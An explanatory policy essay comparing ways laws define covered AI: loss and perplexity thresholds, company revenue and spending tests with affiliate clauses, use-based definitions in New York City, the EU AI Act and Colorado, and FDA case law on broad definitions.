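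OpenAI published pretraining loss figures for 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Tracking loss would have alerted a regulator to the recent acceleration, but it would have been much less informative before then. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

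Kaplan's reply for Anthropic lists OpenAI's loss figures alongside scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the numbers. The table below applies two hypothetical laws to four of the models. One law covers any model with a loss of 0.89 or lower, and the other covers any model that scores at least 140 on the index.

| Model | Loss (approx.) | Index score | Covered by the loss law? | Covered by the index law? |
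|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

The loss law covers only GPT-4.5 and misses the two most capable models. Raising the threshold would not help much, since any threshold high enough to include o1 would also include GPT-4o, the weakest of the four. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

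Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast a perplexity threshold would go out of date. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, index scores rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so directly, especially since developers under a cap would put more effort into methods it didn't restrict.

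Kaplan also objects that perplexity is easy to game. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, he points out that developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the test. Even an innocent choice, such as how to divide text into tokens, affects it. If a model's total loss on a passage is 200 and the developer divides the passage into 250 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.8 and the perplexity is $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$. With 200 tokens, the average is 1.0 and the perplexity is about 2.7. A developer could therefore make a model seem weaker by using longer tokens.

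An auditor can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could easily assemble a shared test text for all developers, which would remove another obstacle to comparison. They are less sure what to do if a company trains on data that makes its model worse at predicting the test text and auditors cannot easily undo the effect. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines suggest. Pachocki acknowledges that comparing laboratories is difficult and that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, and he proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

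The more serious problem is that a limit would, Kaplan expects, lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be less safe. A coverage definition based on loss would create the same incentive, since a company could stay outside the law by pretraining a smaller model and giving it much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the laboratories to check the results. This brings back the difficulties of testing, but perplexity could still help regulators decide which models to test first. Kaplan thinks loss indicates a model's minimum capability but is a poor guide to its maximum. Regulators would therefore have good reason to test a model with a low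 loss, but little reason to exempt one because its loss is high.

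## Company thresholds: covering the developer instead of the model

Compute, test scores and perplexity all describe one model at a time. A company threshold depends on the developer's size, and the duties can extend to everything the developer does with advanced AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for this choice. Dean Ball wrote it with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, before Ball joined the White House science office. The paper addresses only the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems and leaves open how strict the duties should be.

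### Risks that belong to the company

A developer can be dangerous even if each of its models would pass inspection. It might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A law that only required tests of covered models would miss both failures.

Models can also be riskier when combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable AI agent that lacks non-public information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. The agent could act on the weaker model's information. Developers increasingly build such combinations through scaffolding, the software that connects models to tools and to each other. A hundred small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large model, even though none was trained with enough compute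 to cross a threshold.

US law regulates drugs mainly as products and banks largely as companies. What a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, since developers keep monitoring and changing their systems after release. The comparison fits a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers better than it fits an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall.

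Covering the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing models, so a law that requires a report on each new model must specify how much change makes an old one new. A covered company could instead report at fixed intervals and before any major decision, whether or not it calls a model new. A capability threshold also gives a developer a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring the developer under the law. A threshold based on company size doesn't create this incentive.

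### Spending as the trigger

The paper's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Lawmakers could count spending on compute alone, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any such trigger to need fewer updates than a model-based one, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do.

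They also object that regulators could count training compute in many ways, but the same is true of spending. Suppose a company buys $2.4 billion of chips that will last four years and uses half of them for AI research. If the law counts the purchase price, the company has spent $1.2 billion on research this year and is covered. If the law spreads the cost over the chips' lifetime, the figure is $300 million. Such questions are easier to settle than questions about synthetic data because accountants have long experience with them, but a statute would still have to specify how to count spending.

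In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball makes a separate argument about incentives. Compute costs money, so developers try to use less of it even when no law applies, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so. Companies seldom want to be smaller, so a threshold based on company size usually has no such incentive to reinforce. He concedes that size rules for banks have created incentive problems, which economists have documented at length.

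This argument supports a revenue test better than the spending test in the Carnegie paper, because research spending is also a cost. The best reply is that efficiency lowers the cost of each model but not necessarily the developer's total spending. A developer that learns to train a model for half the price can train two, and competition gives it good reason to. Its total spending may then hold steady while the compute needed for any given ability falls.

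### How current laws use company size

The three state laws combine a model test with a company test. A developer of a model above their 10²⁶ threshold counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, shows which duties and penalties depend on that second test. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. Only large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and report regularly on the risks of using their own models internally. The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers,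 so a smaller developer that conceals a safety incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

The safety framework must address cybersecurity, internal governance and internal use, the company-wide risks that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan. They regard this kind of law, with a model-based trigger and company-wide duties, as a sensible intermediate step.

New York's amended RAISE Act replaced a spending test with California's revenue test. The original act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois uses the same revenue test to decide which developers need an annual independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after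 a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

In Congress, the June 2026 House draft would have exempted any developer with $50 million or less in annual revenue, even if it had trained a model above the line. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies this floor as a departure from the state laws, which use revenue only to pick out large developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has no such floor. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), its two higher tiers require both revenue and spending on AI development, counted with affiliates over the previous 36 months:

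| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The $1 billion figure matches the Carnegie clause, but over three years it averages only $333 million a year. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill.

These tiers have political appeal. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, told Ripon Advance that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In October the investor David Sacks attacked a different draft, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because he expected it to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026),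 he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies".

### Affiliate clauses

A company threshold needs a rule about which companies to count together. Suppose a group earns $3 billion a year from its chatbot. It puts the researchers and the model in one subsidiary and the sales staff in another. The sales subsidiary pays the research subsidiary $100 million a year for access. If the law treated each company separately, the research subsidiary would be a frontier developer with too little revenue to count as a large one, and the sales subsidiary would have enough revenue but would not be a frontier developer, because it had never trained a model.

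An affiliate clause prevents this by adding up revenue across companies under common control. California, New York and Illinois all count any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or indirectly. But the June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives defined an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", so a developer could have argued that a subsidiary it owned directly did not count.

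The state clauses add up sister companies' revenue but not their training compute, so two such companies could share the training of one model and each claim to be below the compute threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* addresses this by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. Illinois uses the same wording, but SB 53 leaves "person" undefined.

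The meaning of "control" is also open to dispute. If a technology company with $200 billion in revenue owns 30% of a laboratory and supplies all its chips, the two may or may not be affiliates. New York at least requires a privately held large developer to disclose everyone who owns 5% or more of it. But the laboratories whose ownership officials would most want to check are those that claim to be too small for the large tier, and they do not have to file this disclosure.

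Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about companies splitting themselves up, because courts already look past corporate form in several fields, for example by treating related companies as a single employer in labour law. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. Their argument is persuasive for a subsidiary created the month before a deadline, but less so for a long-standing partnership between two companies that had commercial reasons to stay separate.

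### Do firms stay small to avoid rules?

Evidence from France contradicts the simplest version of Ball's claim about incentives. Many French labour laws, including the duty to set up a works council, apply once a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that French firms clustered just below that number between 1995 and 2007, with more than twice as many at 49 employees as at 50. The paper estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Its main estimate of the loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, falling to 1.3% if wages could adjust freely.

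Large, sophisticated companies respond to thresholds as well. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra requirements on US banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and still more on those above $50 billion. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below either threshold tended to slow their growth after the law passed.

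How far this carries over to AI depends on how long a developer spends near the line. Suppose that being covered costs $C$ a year, that each extra dollar of revenue brings $m$ in profit, and that the threshold is $T$. A developer that would otherwise earn revenue $R$ gains by holding back only if the lost profit is smaller than the cost of compliance:

$$m(R - T) < C, \quad \text{or} \quad R < T + \frac{C}{m}$$

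With invented figures of $10 million for $C$ and 30 cents for $m$, holding back pays only in the first $33 million of revenue above the threshold. If the threshold is $500 million, a developer whose revenue doubles every year would grow from there to $533 million in about five weeks. If it is $50 million, the same developer would take almost nine months to reach $83 million. By contrast, a French firm with 49 employees may stay near its threshold for decades.

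Ball's claim is therefore fairly reliable for a high threshold in a fast-growing industry, but unreliable for one as low as the House draft's. Developers close to either threshold could also delay invoices from December to January to stay below it. This would help less under the FRONTIER Act, because most of the revenue would still fall within its 36-month period.

### Developers that a size test sorts badly

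Whether a threshold measures revenue or spending matters more than clustering does. The table applies four tests to three imaginary developers. Each has trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOP and puts at least two thirds of its AI spending into computing.

| Developer | State laws: large? | Original RAISE Act: covered? | Carnegie clause: covered? | FRONTIER Act (July): large? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue that spends $3 billion a year on AI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
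| Foreign developer with $600 million in annual revenue that spends $400 million a year on AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retailer with $40 billion in annual revenue that spent $200 million on one weak model | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The revenue thresholds fail most seriously with the laboratory in the first row. Investors can pay for years of frontier research before a company sells anything, and during that time the state laws impose only the lighter duties on it and no fines. Even after sales begin, the laws use the previous year's revenue, so a laboratory that earned nothing in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. SB 53 says it aims to cover "well-resourced frontier developers", and California's technology department must review each year whether the definition does so, though it can only recommend changes. A laboratory with billions from investors is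 plainly well resourced. A spending test would cover it, and the Carnegie clause would do so without delay because it counts planned spending.

Company thresholds are harder to enforce against foreign developers. New York's act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, wherever the developer is based, but state officials would struggle to check a foreign private company's accounts or collect a fine from it. Spending thresholds can also miss developers in countries where research costs less. If engineers and electricity cost half as much in another country, a developer there could spend $750 million on research that would cost $1.5 billion in the United States, and escape the Carnegie clause.

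The retailer is an example of over-inclusion. Its revenue comes from groceries, and its model may be useless to an attacker, yet it would have to write a full safety framework. An affiliate clause can impose the same duty on a small laboratory because its parent company is rich. Over-inclusion matters little while the duties are mostly paperwork, but it would be harder to defend if the law required something closer to the constant inspections of a nuclear plant, which Ball and Ramakrishnan describe as the strictest end of the range of possible duties.

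Some researchers would rather keep compute as the main test. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) make this case in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, an Institute for Law & AI comment on a report that preceded SB 53. They argue that the distinctive problems of foundation models come from the models and not from their creators, "who vary considerably". Like Heim and Koessler, they favour compute as a first filter because it is measurable and hard to evade, and they would combine it with capability tests.

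The comment appeared three months before the Carnegie paper, whose arguments answer much of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute doesn't track risk well enough, because a developer can get more from a model by giving it longer to work on each question. They also think that legislators without technical training will find it easier to follow changes in companies than in models. Yet the two sides are close on what to enact. Arnold and Bernardo recommend lighter duties or exemptions for small businesses, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a statute could cover only developers that have both a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and a certain level of spending.

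Neither approach deals well with dangerous abilities that spread to small developers. A threshold of $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending would exempt a start-up even if it could build a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. They argue that the largest developers would still need their own regime, because new kinds of risk will probably appear at those companies first, and that governments should spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Lowering the threshold would cover more small developers, but it would give up the main advantage of a company test, that a regulator with few experts has only a handful of companies to watch.

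## Use-based definitions: covering AI by the decision it makes

Compute, capability and company thresholds would all exempt a small firm that sells landlords a program for rejecting tenants. A use-based definition covers the program because of the decision landlords make with it, regardless of who built it or how much computing it took.

The argument for defining covered AI by its use is that much of the harm people already suffer from software comes from how it is used. A model that ranks songs badly does little damage, but the same model can deprive people of their livelihoods if employers use it to rank job applicants. An applicant who loses a job because of her race suffers the same wrong whether the employer used a large language model or a spreadsheet formula, so a law that treats the two differently protects some applicants and not others from the same harm.

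Defining covered AI by the decision it makes also places duties on someone who can carry them out. An employer, unlike the developer of a general-purpose model, knows who applied and can warn them about the software, correct their records or have a person review the decision. Distilling the model into a smaller one doesn't avoid the law either, because the law covers any model used to reject applicants, whatever its size.

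Cavello and colleagues trace the American version of this wording to the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a federal bill that never became law. The bill would have covered "automated decision systems" regardless of the technique they used.

Drafters still have to settle which decisions to cover and how much the software must contribute to them. Legislatures have found it fairly easy to choose the decisions, and most lists include hiring, lending, housing and education. Defining how much the software must contribute has been much harder, because a person is nearly always involved in the decision.

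### New York City's hiring law

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation. The law applies only if the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Since July 2023, employers that use such a tool have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

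The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but under a federal rule of thumb a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. An employer that publishes poor audit results may therefore give evidence to people who want to sue it.

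The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed "substantially assist or replace" to three situations:

1. The employer relies solely on the tool's output and considers nothing else.
2. The output is one of several criteria and carries more weight than any other.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

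Under the rule, a tool that supplies a third of a candidate's marks does not give substantial assistance if another criterion counts for at least as much, even though it does in the everyday sense of the phrase. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review concluded that the law probably covers a tool only when its output is the only factor or the most significant one.

Weight is also a poor measure of influence. Suppose an employer gives 30% of the marks to a software score, 35% to an interview and 35% to experience. Interviewers tend to give everyone similar marks, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the marks for experience vary just as little. The software's scores have a standard deviation of 20. If the three vary independently, the software's share of the variation in final marks is

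$$\frac{(0.30 \times 20)^2}{(0.30 \times 20)^2 + 2\,(0.35 \times 5)^2} \approx 0.85$$

The software largely determines who gets the job, yet it carries less weight than either of the other criteria, so the second test does not cover it. An employer could also have the software score skills and "fit" separately, then count each score for 33% and the interview for 34%.

Most employers can rely on a simpler argument. In NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), Ben Fichter, whose firm audits hiring software, said their usual position is that the tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making", so the law does not apply. This misreads the law, which also covers tools that assist human decisions. But an employer that says its managers weigh the score alongside other factors may well fall outside all three tests, and applicants cannot check whether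 the managers do so. One employer may therefore have to audit software that another can use without an audit.

### What researchers and auditors found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search employers' websites in late 2023 as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers that were hiring in New York City at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

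These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might have an audit that it prefers to hide. The paper calls this "null compliance", a state in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it. The students would also have missed notices that employers send only after someone applies.

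Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, which suggests that the definition is part of the problem. One employer in the study published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market do worse than that, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, which may be less than the cost of a discrimination lawsuit.

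A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department in charge. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violators that no one had complained about.

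Better enforcement would fix the hotline and the careless reviews. It would do less about null compliance, because the review covered 32 companies that had already published audits and did not test the employers that had declared themselves exempt. Complaints are unlikely to expose those employers, because a rejected applicant does not know how much the score counted in the decision.

Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. They acknowledge that the present rule may encourage employers to rely less on software, which could be beneficial. But an employer can get the same exemption by changing only how it describes its hiring. Their proposal would cover some employers that barely look at the score, which is acceptable when the main duties are an audit and a notice.

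### Annex III and the exemption for minor tasks

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) describe two routes into the EU AI Act's high-risk category. One is for AI in products already covered by safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. The other is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The entries are fairly specific. Under employment, for instance, the annex lists systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. As with the drug schedules, people can look up whether they are covered.

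Article 6(3) then exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. It must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improve work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a letter;
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's grading, without replacing the human assessment;
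- prepare for an assessment, for instance by translating documents.

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, decides for itself whether the exemption applies. This resembles New York's arrangement but is harder to abuse. A system that profiles people can never qualify, and profiling includes any automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as their performance at work. Software that ranks CVs does this, so its vendor cannot claim the exemption by saying that a recruiter makes the final choice. The provider must also record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk duties.

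Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a product normally has the same status for every customer. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants takes on the provider's duties. This approach is weak because the provider writes the description of the purpose, much as a manufacturer does with a medical device. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the draft guidelines require this description to be clear and unambiguous. They also cover linked systems and AI agents that act together for a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*. That would make it harder to divide one hiring decision among several "preparatory" tools.

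Nobody yet knows how well the exemption works, because in 2026 a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for Annex III uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved to August 2028. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). The adopted text, in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps registration but requires less information.

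The omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. A component now counts only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Features for convenience or better performance do not count. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus more cosmetic than real and thinks it mainly gave Brussels more time. That is fair for Annex III, but the change for products is more substantial, because manufacturers now have a reason to describe a borderline feature as "user assistance".

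### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado's 2024 act covered an AI system that made a consequential decision about a person or was a "substantial factor" in making one. To count as substantial, a factor needed only to come from an AI system, assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. An employer could not avoid coverage by having a manager make the final decision.

Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. Legislators delayed it to June 2026, and a federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new law, called the old one "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

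The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The 2024 wording was "capable of altering" the outcome. The change to "affects" lets employers argue that a manager who rejected a low-scoring applicant would have rejected her anyway, which would not have mattered under the earlier wording.

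The four versions treat the 30% software score from the earlier example differently.

| Law | What the software must contribute | Is the 30% score covered? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | The only factor, the weightiest one, or one that overrules the rest | No |
| EU AI Act | A use listed in Annex III, with no exemption for profiling | Yes |
| Colorado, 2024 | Help with the decision, and the capacity to alter it | Yes |
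| Colorado, 2026 | More than a trivial factor, and an effect on the outcome | Yes, if it affected the outcome |

Colorado also handles human involvement better than New York. In New York, a manager's judgment can take a tool outside the law's coverage. Colorado instead lets a person who receives an adverse decision ask for human review, which the employer must provide where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision, and must not simply default to the software's output.

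This broad coverage came with lighter duties. The 2024 act required companies to take steps against discrimination, while the new act mostly requires notices, explanations and records. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the new act also dropped legal services from the covered fields. The duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

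Language models create a gap in both New York and Colorado. New York's rule covers predictions and classifications, such as scores, tags and rankings. A model could instead write a paragraph about each candidate, more favourable to some than others, and influence the manager just as much. One Colorado exclusion for summaries does not apply if they contain an inference that materially influences the decision. Another, for tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review, has no such condition, and vendors will probably rely on it.

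### What counts as an AI system

Even a use-based law has to specify what kind of software it covers. The AI Act uses a version of the OECD's definition, under which an AI system is machine-based, operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers" from the data it is given what to produce, whether that is a forecast, a text, a suggestion or a decision. Because adaptation is optional, coverage depends mainly on whether the software "infers". The Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules defined solely by people.

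In February 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines that place four kinds of software outside the definition:

- programs that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods;
- basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database;
- classical heuristics, such as a traditional chess program;
- simple predictions, such as using last year's average sales to forecast next year's.

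The first group causes difficulty because the guidelines mention logistic regression there, and lenders have long used that method to score borrowers. With two facts about a borrower, say income $x_1$ and missed payments $x_2$, it estimates the probability of default as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)}}$$

A computer chooses the three $b$ values to fit the records of past loans. That looks like inference from data, and Annex III lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Yet a lender could cite the guidelines to argue that its credit score is not AI. The guidelines do count early medical expert systems as AI, although people wrote down the knowledge in them by hand. A borrower could therefore lose protection because the lender used an older statistical method, and use-based definitions should avoid such distinctions between methods.

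Lenders could also relabel newer systems. A lender could train a model on its loan records, convert the results into a table of points and have an employee enter the table as fixed rules, so that the finished software only adds up points. The preamble's exclusion should not apply, because the rules did not come from people alone, but an inspector would have to know how the lender made the table. New York's law has a similar gap because it requires a computer to have at least partly identified the inputs and their importance. A tool whose designers chose both by hand is outside the law even if an employer considers nothing but its output.

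Colorado's new law avoids the problem by not mentioning AI in its main definition. It covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Logistic regression and the table of points both qualify. Because the definition would also cover a pocket calculator, the law excludes some tools, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. The 2024 act had a similar list, but software on it lost its exclusion if it became a substantial factor in a decision, a condition the new law drops. A vendor may call its ranking product a database to qualify for the exclusion, and a court would have to consider what the product is rather than what it is called, as courts have done with "stock" in securities law.

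Another exclusion covers chatbots that give consumers information, if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. A developer can meet most of these conditions through its advertising and terms of service. An employer that feeds CVs into such a chatbot probably cannot rely on the exclusion, because the employer intends the forbidden use.

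### Dangers that involve no decision about a person

Use-based definitions suit harms that follow from a decision about an identifiable person. A model that can break into hospital networks may never be used to score a job applicant or assess a loan, so its developer could have no duties under Colorado's law or Annex III, while a small lender with a three-number formula might have many. Adding "cyberattacks" to the list of uses would not help much, because criminals would not register their purposes or notify their victims. The duties would also begin too late to make a developer protect its model from theft during training.

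For this reason the AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately, through the compute and capability tests described in earlier sections. Compute thresholds, in turn, don't cover the lender's formula. A legislature worried about both unfair decisions and dangerous models needs both kinds of definition, and can put them in separate laws.

The 2026 omnibus moved partway from intended use towards capability when it banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Because a ban limited to systems intended for that purpose would have missed general image generators, the Council of the European Union's text also covers a system if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Similar wording could cover a model that foreseeably helps people build weapons. But the ban binds providers only when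 they put a system on the market or into service, so it would place no duty on a developer whose model was stolen before release.

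## Whether courts widen or narrow broad definitions: drugs, devices and agency power

Drafters who choose a broad definition depend on how judges read it. Supporters expect courts to apply it to products nobody foresaw, as they did when they held that some sales of orange groves and crypto tokens were investment contracts. Critics expect courts to narrow it once an agency uses it to regulate an industry the law had long left alone. If the critics are right, a broad definition protects the public less than it appears to, and the agency may learn this only after years of work on a rule.

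The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 is a good test of how courts treat broad definitions, because its own are very broad and courts have argued over them for decades. A drug includes any article "intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease", and any article other than food "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The definition of a medical device uses nearly the same two phrases but covers instruments, machines and similar objects. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces both.

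### A paper disc that counted as a drug

In the 1950s, hospitals began using small paper discs soaked in antibiotics to choose a treatment. A technician grows microbes from a patient's blood or urine and lays the disc on the culture, so the disc never touches the patient. If a clear ring appears around the disc, the antibiotic works against that infection.

Doctors and hospitals complained that the discs were unreliable, so in 1960 the FDA began requiring makers to have each batch certified before sale. It could require certification only for antibiotic drugs. Devices needed no approval at the time, and the agency could act only against mislabelled or adulterated ones. When officials seized a shipment from Difco Laboratories in 1962, the courts had to decide whether a paper disc used in a laboratory was a drug.

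Two lower courts ruled that the disc was not a drug. The trial judge accepted that the definition literally covered it but thought it "ridiculous" to apply it that way. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. An Article of Drug . . . Bacto-Unidisk* (1969). Chief Justice Earl Warren relied on the Act's history, in which the sponsor had wanted to reach fraudulent machines as well as medicines, and Congress gave devices a separate definition only because senators thought it absurd to call crutches and bathroom scales drugs. Warren also reasoned that courts should read a public health law broadly, and that testing antibiotics would achieve little if a faulty disc led the doctor to pick the wrong one.

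Justice William Douglas dissented, saying that it would be hard to write a clearer description of the disc than the Act's own definition of a device. He had the better argument on the text. The majority's reading made patients safer mainly because, in 1969, only products classed as drugs had to be tested before sale.

Congress ended the need for such readings with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. As Papagiannopoulos explains in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, the amendments introduced review before sale and sorted devices into classes by risk. The amended definition also names "in vitro reagent", a substance for testing samples outside the body. Congress thus accepted the Court's view that such products needed oversight and gave them a more natural place in the Act.

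### Tobacco

Cigarettes fit the Act's words at least as well as the disc did. In 1996 the FDA concluded that nicotine is a drug and that a cigarette is a device for delivering it, and issued rules to keep tobacco away from children. The agency had to show that manufacturers intended nicotine to affect the body, even though the companies made no health claims. It argued that any manufacturer could foresee the effects, that people smoked mainly to get them, and that companies had designed cigarettes to supply active doses of nicotine.

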